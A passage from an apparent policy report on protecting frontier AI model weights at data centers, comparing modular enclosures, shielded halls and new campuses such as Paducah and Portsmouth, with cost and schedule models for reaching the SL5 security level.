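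Each module might need only 27 links, which would cut the total from about 14,300 to about 900. But a model spread across several modules needs many more, and researchers would lose the freedom to use any group of chips for any job. Modules also create a security problem if each holds a complete copy of the model, because a thief needs to get into only one of the 34.

Larger modules reduce the problem. Schöne's *Jülich supercomputer Jupiter starts trial operation* describes double containers with room for 20 racks. At JUPITER's power density, each could draw about 2.7 megawatts, so 11 would be enough for 30 megawatts. But only 16 of JUPITER's 52 containers hold computing racks, and the rest hold power equipment, storage and staff areas. A 30-megawatt version would have about 90 containers in total.

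### One hall from prefabricated panels

For training, a single shielded hall looks better than separate modules because the fast links stay inside and guards have a few doors to watch instead of dozens. The fabricator can make the panels while other crews prepare the site. But crews have to assemble and weld the panels and run the first shielding tests before installing the racks, so the hall saves less time than finished modules do.

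The hall's size is the main uncertainty. At 1,800 square meters, it would be 36 times the limit in NAVFAC's guide to demountable rooms. A 60-meter steel wall expands about 14 millimeters when it warms by 20 degrees Celsius, so the hall would need expansion joints, which USACE's guide omits. A worn seal in one large hall also exposes the whole cluster, whereas with separate modules an operator could shut down the faulty one and keep the others running.

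A sensible compromise is to weld the hall on site and place ordinary factory-made power and cooling modules outside it. These modules never handle model weights, so they need protection mainly from sabotage. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that using factory-built power equipment alone cuts the time to get a hall ready from 16.7 months to about 13. The panels could also go inside an empty factory, which already has outer walls and a roof.

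### What a module inherits from its host

A secure module on a commercial site still depends on the host's fence, guards, staff and power supply. Critics can fairly question how much thick walls protect the module if the host's technicians can walk up to it and switch off the cooling.

A strong inner boundary reduces how much protection against theft the outer one must provide. If an enclosure has its own locks, alarms and cleared technicians, the host's staff have no reason to enter it. Better shielding can also replace some of the guarded ground around the enclosure. The host's guards still matter if they respond to its alarms.

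The reply is much weaker for sabotage, because a disloyal employee of the host could cut the power or stop the chilled water without touching the enclosure. Isambard-AI's security redesign also shows that a module in a parking lot can need measures that one inside a secure facility wouldn't. Schöne similarly noted that JUPITER's container village stands at the edge of a forest, whereas most supercomputers sit in well-protected rooms.

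Some modules also come with remote management. Alam and colleagues say theirs were designed for remote operation, and the university's support staff and its suppliers can see the monitoring data. A developer aiming for SL5 would have to cut or restrict this remote access, as it would in an existing hall.

### The jobs that suit an enclosure

Key management is probably the best use for these enclosures. The machines that hold encryption keys fit in a rack or two and need little power or cooling, so a small welded room can house them with very few openings. Keys also benefit most from strong shielding because they are so short. Storing model weights is nearly as suitable, since the files take up little space and the room needs fast links only when staff load or save them.

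Inference also suits modules well, because a copy of a model can run within one module and needs no fast connection to other modules. If each of a module's 432 accelerators generates 1,000 tokens per second, the module outputs about 14 megabits of text per second. Its training links could carry more than ten million times that much. A developer could send encrypted weights to each module on drives and let only text out through a slow, one-way connection. It could add modules one at a time as demand grew.

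A developer that wants modular enclosures has to order them early. Bontigui and colleagues report that Vertiv, a large supplier, has lead times of more than 12 months for its modular products. That is more than twice the SL5 Task Force's six-month target for switching to SL5, so enclosures would help meet the target only if they were already on site, or at least in storage, with the foundations and power connections ready.

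For training at around 30 megawatts, one protected hall is a better choice than dozens of small modules. At 450 megawatts, a developer would need nearly 500 one-megawatt modules, or 15 such halls, along with a power supply that few existing sites have. Factory-made parts would still save time at that size, but the developer would be using them to build a new campus.

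## Purpose-built campuses near large power supplies

A company that builds on empty land can avoid most of the problems of converting an existing data center, as long as it makes each security decision early enough in construction to act on it. It can rarely choose its location freely, because it usually has to build where it can get enough electricity. The US government is now leasing land with good power connections for campuses of more than a gigawatt, and OpenAI plans to train frontier models on at least one of them. The government's published terms cover energy, money and permits in some detail but set no security level for the models.

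### Decisions with a deadline

Distance is the first consideration because a company can't easily add it after choosing the land. Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*, a law firm's summary of the government's offers, lists about 785 acres available at a former uranium plant in Paducah, Kentucky. If that land were a single square, a hall in the middle would be about 850 meters from the edge. A radio signal from the hall would be about 19 dB weaker there than at the 100-meter fence considered earlier, or roughly a seventieth of the power. Only a few halls can fit in the middle, so a designer would put the model weights there and surround them with buildings that need less protection.

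The designers can also give the protected hall its own electrical feeder, chillers and fiber duct, and put pumps and switchgear where technicians can reach them without passing the racks. They have to reserve the space before the utility decides where the substation will go. They also have to include shielding in the drawings before crews pour the floor, because the shield's welded steel floor goes under the concrete.

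The developer needs a construction security plan before the first contract. Vetting everyone on a campus with tens of thousands of construction jobs is unrealistic, but vetting the crew of one hall may be manageable. The electrical and mechanical work in a conventional 30-megawatt hall takes 360,000 hours, or about 180 people working for a year. If the developer fences off that hall as a separate building site with its own gate and material store, it can concentrate its checks on those people and the structural crews.

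A sole tenant doesn't share the building with other companies, but the landlord's technicians may still run it. The best time to negotiate who may enter is before signing the lease, when the landlord still needs a customer.

### Why electricity picks the site

*The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), modeled a 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries. In the United States, opening a year late costs about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of the site's lifetime value of roughly $10 billion. Doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million, and losing the usual state tax incentives costs $338 million. At full capacity the site earns nearly $200 million a month, and electricity takes less than a tenth of that. Developers therefore choose sites more for how soon they can connect to power than for the price of electricity.

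These figures depend on assumptions about future chip rental prices, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues trust the trends more than any single number. But the ranking helps explain why security has had little influence on where companies build. A three-month delay costs about $178 million in the model, so a company will resist a security review that delays the opening by that long. It has less reason to object if the review happens while it is already waiting for power.

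### From land to running chips

The study's appendix has some of the best public figures on how long the wait is. Phillips-Robins and colleagues started with 23 US sites that Epoch AI tracks and dropped three that had no start date. For the rest, they measured the time from announcement or first construction to the first working phase, counting planned openings as well as actual ones. Sites that relied mainly on their own generators averaged 13 months, and sites that relied on the grid averaged 25. The first 147 megawatts at Abilene took 13 months.

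The final estimates were raised to 18 and 30 months because grid queues have grown since the earlier projects, the projects Epoch AI tracks may be unusually fast, and xAI ran turbines in Memphis before it had air permits. The estimates also include another year to bring all 100 megawatts into use.

These estimates leave out the search for land and the early permits. The Department of Energy's plan for its Idaho site covers more of the process. McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues (2025), in *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers*, report that the department expects six to 18 months for design, permits, finance and ordering equipment with long delivery times, then one to two years for construction, for a total of one and a half to three and a half years.

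The table combines these figures with Bontigui and colleagues' estimates for groundworks and commissioning. The last column is a judgment about when each security decision must be made.

| Stage | Duration | Security decisions due |
|---|---|---|
| Site control | Nearly 9 months at Paducah, from request for offers to chosen developer | Distance, neighbors |
| Design, permits and finance | 6–18 months | Construction security plan, position of the shield |
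| Power, alongside the other stages | 18 months to first operation with on-site generation, 30 with the grid | Separate feeder, space for filters and batteries |
| Groundworks and shell | About 5 months for groundworks | Steel under the floor, vetted structural crews |
| Fit-out | Part of 1–2 years of construction | Vetted electricians and pipefitters, few openings |
| Commissioning | 3–8 months | Shielding tests and a search for hidden devices |

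Getting power to a campus can take much longer than the averages suggest. TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*, a summary of an earlier RAND study, reports that grid connection requests take four to seven years in places such as Virginia. A new transmission line takes ten years on average, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. Generating power on site avoids the queue but requires turbines, and IFP noted in early 2025 that the largest turbine manufacturer had reportedly sold out beyond 2030.

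A company that already had land and announced a campus in December 2026 could expect to start running its first chips there between June 2028 and June 2029. That just fits the SL5 Task Force's aim of having SL5 available by 2028 or 2029. A company still looking for land will probably miss that target unless it finds a site with power ready to use.

To meet the task force's six-month target for switching to SL5, the company could build the hall to the higher standard now and use it for ordinary work in the meantime. But every unescorted visitor before the switch would weaken the record of who has been inside.

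### Paducah

Axios' *DOE eyes 16 federal sites for possible AI data centers* (2025) traces the idea of using government land to an order that President Biden issued at the end of his term. The Department of Energy listed 16 possible sites in April 2025. In July it picked four: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Savannah River in South Carolina, and Paducah. The department offers the land "as is, where is", and the companies pay to build, run and dismantle everything.

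The Paducah plant enriched uranium from the early 1950s until 2013. In July 2026 the Department of Energy chose the investment firm Brookfield to develop and operate a 1.8-gigawatt campus there, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). The energy company NextEra plans two gigawatts of gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries. The department puts the private investment at more than $100 billion and expects construction to finish in 2031. Kentucky's utility regulator still had to approve the power agreement when the department announced the deal.

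The announcement names no AI company as a tenant. Until one signs, Brookfield cannot know which halls will hold frontier model weights or how strong their walls should be, and it has little reason to pay for shielding that a future tenant may not want.

Nuclear cleanup crews will also be working elsewhere on the roughly 3,550-acre site for decades. ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) gives 2065 as the projected end of the cleanup, which includes demolishing buildings and treating contaminated groundwater. The crews may well be easier to control than the public on a city street, but the AI tenant won't choose who is on them.

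The same article reports that the department picked the engineering contractor Amentum in July to negotiate a lease for an AI data center and power plant at Savannah River.

### Portsmouth

The larger project is at another former uranium plant, Portsmouth, near Piketon in southern Ohio. The site was on the list of 16 but was not one of the four picked in 2025. Newsday (2026) reported that officials and SoftBank held a groundbreaking there on March 20, 2026, for a campus of up to ten gigawatts with about as much new power generation.

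On August 17, OpenAI (2026) announced a 20-year lease of about eight gigawatts of data center capacity, partly for "frontier training". SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build, own and operate the data center. The first 800 megawatts should be available in 2028, delivered largely over existing power lines. Construction will continue through 2032.

That first phase would be large enough for any of the training runs estimated earlier, including the 450-megawatt one. The rest depends on equipment that hasn't been built yet. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* describes a new transmission line of about 50 miles, which needs state approval, and a first gas plant of up to two gigawatts. The gas developer wants to start building in early 2027 and begin operating in the third quarter of 2028.

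Going into December 2026, the project had government backing but not all of its permits. An assistant energy secretary was still promoting it in Cincinnati in October, according to *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio* (Steffen, 2026). *Huge gas power plant and data center planned in southern Ohio* (Oil & Gas Watch, 2026) reported on November 19 that Ohio regulators were considering the first gas plant, now put at 1.7 gigawatts. Under the federal permitting schedule, key parts of the environmental review were due to be completed in late December. In July the state's environmental agency had found a water-quality filing incomplete and asked for more information on wetlands and endangered species.

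OpenAI will be the only announced tenant in a new building, which is close to the ideal for a secure campus, but it won't own or run the building. It can still write security requirements into the design because it is working with Nvidia on design, testing and commissioning.

However, the financing may discourage heavily shielded halls with few doors, which might be harder to rent out again. Nvidia has promised to cover up to $105 billion of the owners' losses if OpenAI fails to pay, and it could then help find another tenant. Everyone who carries that risk has an interest in halls that any AI company could move into.

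### What the government asks in return

None of the published terms for these sites sets a security level for AI models. The Department of Energy said it would judge offers for Paducah on technological readiness, financial viability and plans for permits (*U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*, 2025). It used the same three criteria at Oak Ridge. The Idaho solicitation comes closest because its objectives include "secure, scalable" infrastructure, but McDonald and colleagues mention no standard that would define "secure".

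Sweetspot, a service that summarizes government tenders, reports that tenants at Oak Ridge face restrictions on foreign ownership. These restrictions may keep a hostile state from leasing the land, but they don't protect against its spies.

The Department of Energy does attach conditions to AI projects when they serve its goals. Its *Powering America's AI Future* explains the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which is meant to stop data centers from raising other customers' electricity bills. A similar pledge on model security would be just as easy to write, but compliance would be much harder to check.

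The final leases could be stricter than the solicitations, because the parties negotiate them after the department has chosen a developer. So far, the department is publicly offering land, along with any existing power lines, water and fiber. The federal permitting record for Portsmouth describes about 1,300 acres of private land next to the government site, while OpenAI says the campus covers both private and government land. Government fences and guards therefore might not protect a tenant's halls.

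OpenAI's announcement doesn't commit the Portsmouth campus to SL4 or SL5, and the department's Paducah announcement doesn't mention either level. Companies may be planning strong protection without saying so, and they have some reason to keep quiet, since naming a level tells an attacker what to prepare for. But a company that has made no public commitment can drop the plan when it becomes expensive without anyone outside knowing.

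### RAND's ranking of sites

RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026), the most systematic public comparison of sites, also leaves out security. It assessed 17 Department of Energy sites, two private data centers and three retired plants to find where enough power for very large AI data centers might exist by 2030. It compared them in five categories: energy supply, the energy system, supporting infrastructure, environmental factors, and governance and community considerations.

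Most sites showed moderate potential. The highest ranked were Stargate and Pantex, both in Texas, and the Kansas City National Security Campus in Missouri. Pantex assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons, and the Kansas City campus makes non-nuclear parts for them. Both already have guards and staff with security clearances, so adding security as a sixth category might well have raised their scores. Neither is among the four sites the department picked in 2025.

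An earlier RAND paper, *Accelerating Large-Scale Grid Infrastructure Projects to Win the AI Race*, rated Portsmouth only a medium-potential site. It considered the Rockport power plant in Indiana the most feasible single site, with an estimated 4.2 gigawatts by 2030. SoftBank and OpenAI still chose Portsmouth, with federal support and a plan to build the missing generation themselves. A ranking based on existing power is less useful for predicting where a company will build if it can afford to add its own generation.

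### Faster permits in exchange for security

In early 2025 IFP proposed "Special Compute Zones", areas where the government would help finance new power plants and speed up permits for AI clusters of at least five gigawatts. In return, AI and computing companies would have to commit to protecting their technology from foreign adversaries.

IFP argued that competition leads companies to underinvest in security even if they would all prefer to be safer, because a company that spends heavily on security, or slows down for it, falls behind rivals that don't. IFP wanted the government to make security commercially worthwhile by tying it to something every company needs. Biden's order had included some security requirements, but IFP considered them too weak to prevent the theft of strategically important technology.

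Carnegie's numbers suggest that the government had something valuable to trade in faster permits. If a three-month delay costs a 100-megawatt site about $178 million, a permit that arrives three months sooner should be worth roughly as much. But companies can decline the trade. A developer that can get power on private land in Texas in 13 months has no reason to accept government inspectors in exchange for a faster permit elsewhere.

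The Trump administration has adopted something like the first half of the deal. It revoked Biden's order in July 2025, issued its own order to speed up permits, and began offering federal land. In June 2026 federal officials accepted Portsmouth into FAST-41, a program that coordinates environmental reviews and publishes deadlines for them. OpenAI's eight-gigawatt lease is larger than the minimum size IFP had in mind. None of these projects' published terms include the second half of the deal, a security commitment in exchange.

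The government still has some leverage because Portsmouth needs federal and state permits for later phases and the department has not yet settled every lease. But it loses leverage with each permit it grants without security conditions.

### What a new site makes harder

Problems that hardly affect an existing data center can stall a new campus. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call opposition to data centers a "genuine political groundswell" and warn that lawsuits and local resistance can delay projects for years. At Portsmouth, OpenAI and SB Energy have promised $80 million for a community fund. The first gas plant alone could emit more than nine million tons of greenhouse gases a year, in a county with one of Ohio's highest cancer rates. Gearino (2026) reported in *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed* that analysts saw more potential pitfalls than promise in the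 project.

Winning local support can also conflict with security. OpenAI and SB Energy have said they will prioritize local workers and contractors, and they expect 35,000 construction jobs over six years. Data Center Frontier points out that rural regions rarely have to supply so many electricians, pipefitters and controls technicians. If cleared workers are also scarce there, the developer has to bring them in from elsewhere or accept less vetting.

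The same shortage of workers continues after a campus opens. By the staffing ratio used earlier, keeping two people in each of ten Red Zones around the clock would take about 100 employees, not counting guards or repair crews. That is a sixth of the 600 permanent jobs expected at Paducah. A company that wants its researchers to work inside the protected network also has to either persuade them to move or build secure offices in a city and connect those offices to the campus by encrypted links.

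Larger sites are also harder to guard. The Portsmouth complex would cover 1,501 acres. If it were square, its opposite corners would be about 3.5 kilometers apart, slightly more than the 3.3 kilometers a guard can drive in five minutes. A single guard post in the middle could meet the five-minute limit on open ground, but gates and winding roads would use up much of the spare time.

A campus this large is also a conspicuous target, and regulators publish its acreage and schedule. During this year's war, Iran's military publicly threatened OpenAI's planned Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates, and Iranian drones had already struck Amazon's sites in the region. Such attacks are much less likely in Ohio, but concentrating eight gigawatts in one place gives a saboteur an unusually valuable target. Large on-site gas plants add pipelines and control systems that need protection.

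Smaller secure sites near existing substations would avoid some of these problems. A single 30-megawatt hall would not need a 50-mile transmission line or thousands of workers, and it would attract less attention. It would suit a developer that wants to protect one training run, but not one that expects to do most of its research at a secure site.

The first buildings at Portsmouth may lack a record of vetted workers and materials, even though they are new. The project broke ground in March 2026, five months before OpenAI announced its lease, and the announcement doesn't mention a construction security plan. Later phases run through 2032, so there is still time to build some of them more securely. A 30-megawatt hall would be less than half a percent of OpenAI's eight gigawatts, and even 450 megawatts would be under 6 percent. OpenAI could set aside one building for secure construction, but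 it would have to tell SB Energy before the contractors start on it.

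## Cost and time compared

A developer needs a rough estimate of what security adds to the cost and schedule before setting aside a building for secure construction. No developer, landlord or contractor has published either figure for an AI data hall. A simple model can still compare the three routes if every guess is labeled, and only a few of the guesses affect the ranking.

The example site has 100 megawatts of computing. On the first route, the owner closes the hall and upgrades all of it. On the second, a contractor adds a 30-megawatt secure enclosure to the same site and the other 70 megawatts stay as they are. On the third, the developer builds a new 100-megawatt secure hall on land it already controls. For each route:

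total cost = security construction + idle hardware + cost of delay

Idle hardware means chips that the company has bought and can't use, while delay means chips that it both buys and switches on later than planned. The model separates the two to avoid counting the cost of the same lost month twice. It leaves out guards, vetting and two-person staffing because every route needs them.

### What a megawatt costs

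Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that each gigawatt of server power costs $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. Per megawatt, that is $30 million for hardware and $14 million for the rest.

Estimates from the brokerage Bernstein have changed more. In late 2025 it put the cost of a gigawatt at about $35 billion, while Nvidia cited $50 to $60 billion (*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, 2025). In June 2026 Bernstein estimated about $47 billion per gigawatt for Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation, including $32 billion for racks (卜, *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*). Foxconn, which assembles such servers, also gave $47 billion (Mujtaba, *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, 2026). In October Bernstein cut its estimate for one rack from $9.1 million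 to $7.52 million, mainly because it revised its memory assumptions (金融界, *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元*, 2026).

A Vera Rubin rack is rated at 220 kilowatts, so the October price equals $34 million per megawatt and the June price $41 million. At the $35 million per megawatt used in the model, computing hardware for 100 megawatts costs $3.5 billion.

The model uses Epoch AI's figure of $14 million per megawatt for the building, or $1.4 billion in total. Turner & Townsend's *Data centre construction cost trends* reports lower figures for the US cities it covers, from $9.5 million per megawatt in Charlotte to $13.3 million in Silicon Valley. Liquid cooling adds 7 to 10 percent, which raises the range to about $10 to $15 million.

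### A guess at the security premium

Nobody has published how much SL5 construction adds to the price of a data hall, so the premium has to be assumed. For a liquid-cooled hall, Turner & Townsend attribute 48 percent of the construction cost to electrical work, 33 percent to mechanical work, 10 percent to the contractor's site costs and fees, and only 9 percent to the shell.

Suppose that security doubles the cost of the shell, adds 10 percent to electrical and mechanical costs to cover filters and pipe treatments, and adds 30 percent to site costs to cover vetting and guarding the crews. The total rises by about 20 percent. If the shell costs three times as much, electrical and mechanical work 30 percent more, and site costs 80 percent more, the total rises by about 50 percent. A light version, which adds 30 percent to the cost of the shell and 3 percent to electrical and mechanical costs,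 raises the total by about 5 percent.

For a 100-megawatt hall, these premiums come to $70 million, $280 million and $700 million. The middle figure is less than 6 percent of the $4.9 billion combined cost of the building and its hardware.

Two published figures help to judge the range, though neither measures the same cost. MIRI's retrofit design needs up to $150,000 in parts for each group of eight racks, or at most about $13 million for a site this size. That is a fifth of the low case, but it excludes labor and a full shield. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls for an extra $2 billion in cyber and physical defenses for US data centers by 2030. At the middle premium, that would cover seven halls. The think tank took its figure from a property broker's cost guide, so the figure is probably far too low for protection against a state.

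### What an idle hall costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that operators replace their chips every four years. Spreading $3.5 billion evenly over that time gives:

$3.5 billion ÷ 1,461 days ≈ $2.4 million a day

$2.4 million × 180 days ≈ $430 million

A separate model by Epoch AI gives a similar result, with a full annual cost of $8.5 million per megawatt for a typical AI data center, or about $420 million for 100 megawatts over 180 days. That includes electricity and the building, but it spreads the hardware cost over more than four years. The same 180 days would cost about $640 million if the hardware lasted three years and about $345 million if it lasted seven.

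These sums are what the company paid for the lost days, which may be worth much more. A 180-day closure would lose about $1.2 billion in revenue at the rental prices Phillips-Robins and colleagues use, which come to nearly $200 million a month. A developer that uses the chips itself would have to pay roughly that much to rent replacements, if it could find any.

A late opening is much cheaper than a closure. The same study's figure for a three-month delay is $178 million, or about $59 million a month. A site that opens late buys its chips later and still gets four years of use from them, whereas the chips in a closed hall keep aging.

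Closing a quarter of the hall at a time saves money only if the crews finish a smaller area faster. If each quarter is shut for 180 days, the owner still loses $430 million, spread over two years.

The better way to save is to do the security work between hardware generations. After four years the old racks have to come out and the new ones probably need heavier power and cooling equipment, so the hall closes whether or not anyone is adding security. Suppose this normal changeover takes 120 days and the security work extends it to 180. The old chips are already written off and the owner can have the new ones delivered after the work, so no hardware sits idle. The remaining 60-day delay costs about $120 million at the rate above, more than 70 percent less than the $430 million.

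The saving depends on how long the changeover would have taken anyway. If it needed only 30 days, the security work would add 150 days, and that delay would cost nearly $300 million. The changeover also has to come soon enough to meet the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029. A hall filled in 2024 is due for new chips in 2028, but one filled in 2026 isn't due until 2030.

### Low, middle and high cases

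| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware per MW | $35 million | $35 million | $35 million | Assumed, close to Bernstein's October figure |
| Ordinary building per MW | $14 million | $14 million | $14 million | Epoch AI |
| Hardware life | 4 years | 4 years | 4 years | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| Security premium on the building | 5% | 20% | 50% | Assumed |
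| Cost of the same work in an existing hall | 1× | 1.5× | 2× | Assumed |
| Closure for the refit | 90 days | 180 days | 365 days | Assumed |
| Enclosure before premium, as share of an ordinary building | 30% | 50% | 100% | Assumed |
| Racks off while moving to the enclosure | 15 days | 30 days | 90 days | Assumed |
| Later opening of the new hall | None | 3 months | 12 months | Length assumed, price from Phillips-Robins and colleagues |

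In the low and middle cases, the enclosure costs less than an ordinary building because it uses the host site's substation, generators and chillers. Its 30 megawatts come from the site's existing supply, and its racks come from the old hall, where they keep running until the enclosure is ready. In the high case, the enclosure needs its own full set of equipment.

The results are in millions of dollars, rounded to the nearest ten:

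| Route | Cost item | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refit of 100 MW in use | Security construction | 70 | 420 | 1,400 |
| | Idle hardware | 220 | 430 | 870 |
| | **Total** | **290** | **850** | **2,270** |
| Enclosure of 30 MW | Security construction | 150 | 290 | 630 |
| | Idle hardware | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| | **Total** | **160** | **310** | **690** |
| New hall of 100 MW | Security construction | 70 | 280 | 700 |
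| | Delay | 0 | 180 | 550 |
| | **Total** | **70** | **460** | **1,250** |

The refit is the most expensive option in all three cases. In the high case, its construction work alone costs as much as an ordinary new building. This is plausible, since Stolley and colleagues warn that upgrading an old SCIF can cost more than rebuilding it.

The enclosure has the lowest total cost in the middle and high cases, but it protects less than a third as much computing. In the middle case it costs about $10 million per protected megawatt, compared with $8.5 million for the refit and $4.6 million for the new hall. Its total is lower mostly because it is smaller. Securing only 30 megawatts would cost about $140 million in a new hall and about $255 million in the old hall, both less than the enclosure.

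The comparison between the enclosure and a partial refit shifts in the enclosure's favor if the developer values lost computing at rental prices. Shutting down 30 megawatts for 180 days then costs $360 million instead of $130 million, which brings the partial refit to about $490 million. The enclosure costs less, about $350 million, because its racks are off for only a month. Rental prices are probably the better guide at present because computing is scarce.

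### The assumption that reverses the ranking

The new hall looks cheap because the model includes only the cost of the extra security work. That is fair if the developer would have built the hall anyway, and the largest companies are constantly building new halls. A developer that builds only for protection must pay for the whole building, which raises the middle total from $460 million to nearly $1.9 billion. The refit then costs less than half as much as the new hall.

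The two routes cost the same when security is the reason for about 28 percent of the building:

$460 million + 28% × $1.4 billion ≈ $850 million

A growing company that needs the space can set this share near zero. A company that already has enough computing capacity, or whose next campus is years away, should set it much higher, though it could recover some of the money by renting out the old hall.

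No other single assumption changes the cost ranking of the refit and the new hall as clearly. Doing the refit between hardware generations lowers its cost to about $540 million, too close to $460 million for the model to distinguish the two figures. Changing the security premium has little effect on the ranking, because the premium applies to the refit too.

The timing of chip deliveries could narrow the gap a little. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that chips usually arrive at the end of construction, but that longer contracts may fix delivery dates in advance. In that case, a three-month delay to the new hall would leave its chips in a warehouse and cost about $220 million instead of $180 million.

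### Which step sets the date

The timetable starts when the developer decides. For the new hall it assumes that the land is ready. Each cell gives months in the low, middle and high cases:

| Step | Refit | Enclosure | New hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and security plan | 3 / 4 / 6 | 3 / 4 / 6 | While waiting for power |
| Parts made to order | 5 / 8 / 12 | 6 / 12 / 18 | While waiting for power |
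| Power and ordinary construction | None | None | 18 / 24 / 30 |
| Installing and testing the shield | 3 / 6 / 12 | 2 / 3 / 6 | 0 / 3 / 12 extra |
| Moving racks from the old hall | None | 0.5 / 1 / 3 | None |
| Accreditation by the company | 1 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 3 |
| **Total** | **12 / 19 / 33** | **12.5 / 21 / 36** | **19 / 28 / 45** |

The power figures for the new hall come from Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who average their estimates for on-site and grid power to get 24 months for the United States. The middle figure for the enclosure's parts wait is based on the year or more that Vertiv quotes for modules. The other durations are assumptions. The new hall's total covers the time until its first section opens, and filling all 100 megawatts takes about another year.

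A new hall's opening date usually depends on when it gets power, because the designers can finish the security plan and order the filters while they wait. The American Security Project reports that about 60 percent of the data center capacity planned for 2027 was stalled in May 2026, with power supply the main constraint on construction. A project waiting for power could double its shielding budget without opening later.

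In a refit the power is already there, so the shielding determines when the work can be finished. Scaling up the earlier estimate of 315 power-line filters for 30 megawatts gives about 1,050 for 100 megawatts. If a manufacturer delivered 30 a week, the order would take about eight months, so the owner should not close the hall until the last filter arrives. For the enclosure, 315 filters would take less than three months at the same rate, so the larger factory-made power and cooling equipment is more likely to cause the wait.

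Accreditation takes little time if the company accredits its own hall, as the SL5 draft allows. Government accreditation normally takes 12 to 18 months. If it starts on the first day and runs alongside the other work, it finishes before that work does in all three middle cases. If the accrediting official first gets involved when the room is finished, accreditation determines the completion date on every route, and the refit takes 30 to 36 months instead of 19.

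In the middle case, a developer that decided in December 2026 would have a refitted hall in July 2028, an enclosure in September 2028 and the first part of a new hall in April 2029. All three dates meet the task force's target. In the high case, the first part of a new hall would not be ready until September 2030, which misses the target.

In the middle case, the refit costs $390 million more than the new hall and protects the weights nine months sooner, so each month gained costs about $43 million. A developer might well pay that if it thinks a state is already trying to steal its model, but probably wouldn't if it is two years from having a model that a state would try to steal.

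### Building ready for SL5

A fourth option is to build the new hall with the features that are hard to add later and run it as an ordinary hall until the developer needs SL5. During construction, crews lay steel under the floor, install shielded walls and doors, and leave space and connections for filters and separate cooling. The developer adds the air gap, the two-person rule and the limit on how fast data can leave later. The task force's goal of switching within six months depends on something like this, since even the fastest refit in the table takes a year. This option also fits the IAPS advice to build security in at the outset.

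The choice is between paying a premium now and paying more later, if the need arises. Let:

- P be the extra cost today
- A be the cost of switching a ready hall to SL5
- L be the cost of upgrading an ordinary hall instead
- p be the probability that the developer will need SL5
- d be the discount on money spent later

Building ready costs P + p × d × A on average, and waiting costs p × d × L. The two are equal when:

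p = P ÷ (d × (L − A))

Take the middle premium of $280 million for P and the middle refit cost of $850 million for L. Assume that switching costs $100 million and happens in two years. At the 6 percent cost of capital that Phillips-Robins and colleagues use, d is 0.89. Then:

p = 280 ÷ (0.89 × 750) ≈ 42%

Building ready is the cheaper choice if the developer thinks the chance of needing SL5 in that hall is above 42 percent. The result is sensitive to the inputs:

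| Change to the example | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Lost computing valued at rental prices | 21% |
| Each month of earlier protection worth $50 million | 22% |
| Building ready also delays the opening by three months | 69% |
| The later refit can wait for a hardware change | 72% |

The third row is the 13 months of earlier protection gained because a switch takes six months and a refit takes 19. The fourth row is a good reason to schedule the extra work while the site is already waiting for power.

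A cheaper option is to install only the steel floor and ducts and reserve the space. If that costs $100 million now and leaves $300 million of work for later, the break-even probability falls to about 20 percent. But the filters alone would take eight months to arrive, so the hall couldn't switch within six months. A developer could buy the filters and doors early and store them, but would then pay much of the later cost now.

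Developers' own forecasts suggest a fairly high probability of needing SL5. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, the situation SL5 is mainly meant for. A company that believes such a forecast, and accepts that it will need SL5 then, should put the probability well above 42 percent for at least one of its halls. It doesn't need to prepare all of them. Preparing 30 megawatts would cost about $80 million at the middle premium, less than 2 percent of the price of the hall and its hardware.

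The main argument for waiting is that the requirements may change. The standard is a first draft that doesn't yet specify whether a weight enclave needs its own rack, room or building, so a company could spend $280 million on the wrong shield. Seals also wear while the hall is used for ordinary work, and the developer has to escort contractors from the first day if it wants an unbroken record of who has been inside.

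Vetted staff have to be ready as well as the hall. Thiergart and colleagues set out five levels of staff vetting, and the top two include verified interviews with the person and their references. A company that started vetting when it decided to switch could easily spend the six months on vetting alone.

### Will a developer give up the time?

Anthropic recently delayed the pretraining of its next model, partly for security. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, listed the delay among several steps the company had taken. The passage, as quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, gives a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January. Its main purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, meaning how reliably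 the model behaves as its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Both leading companies had already paused training that year after problems arose. Nolan (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, and that OpenAI had stopped some training for two weeks. The November delay is better evidence for this question because Anthropic chose it in advance, as a company choosing a refit would.

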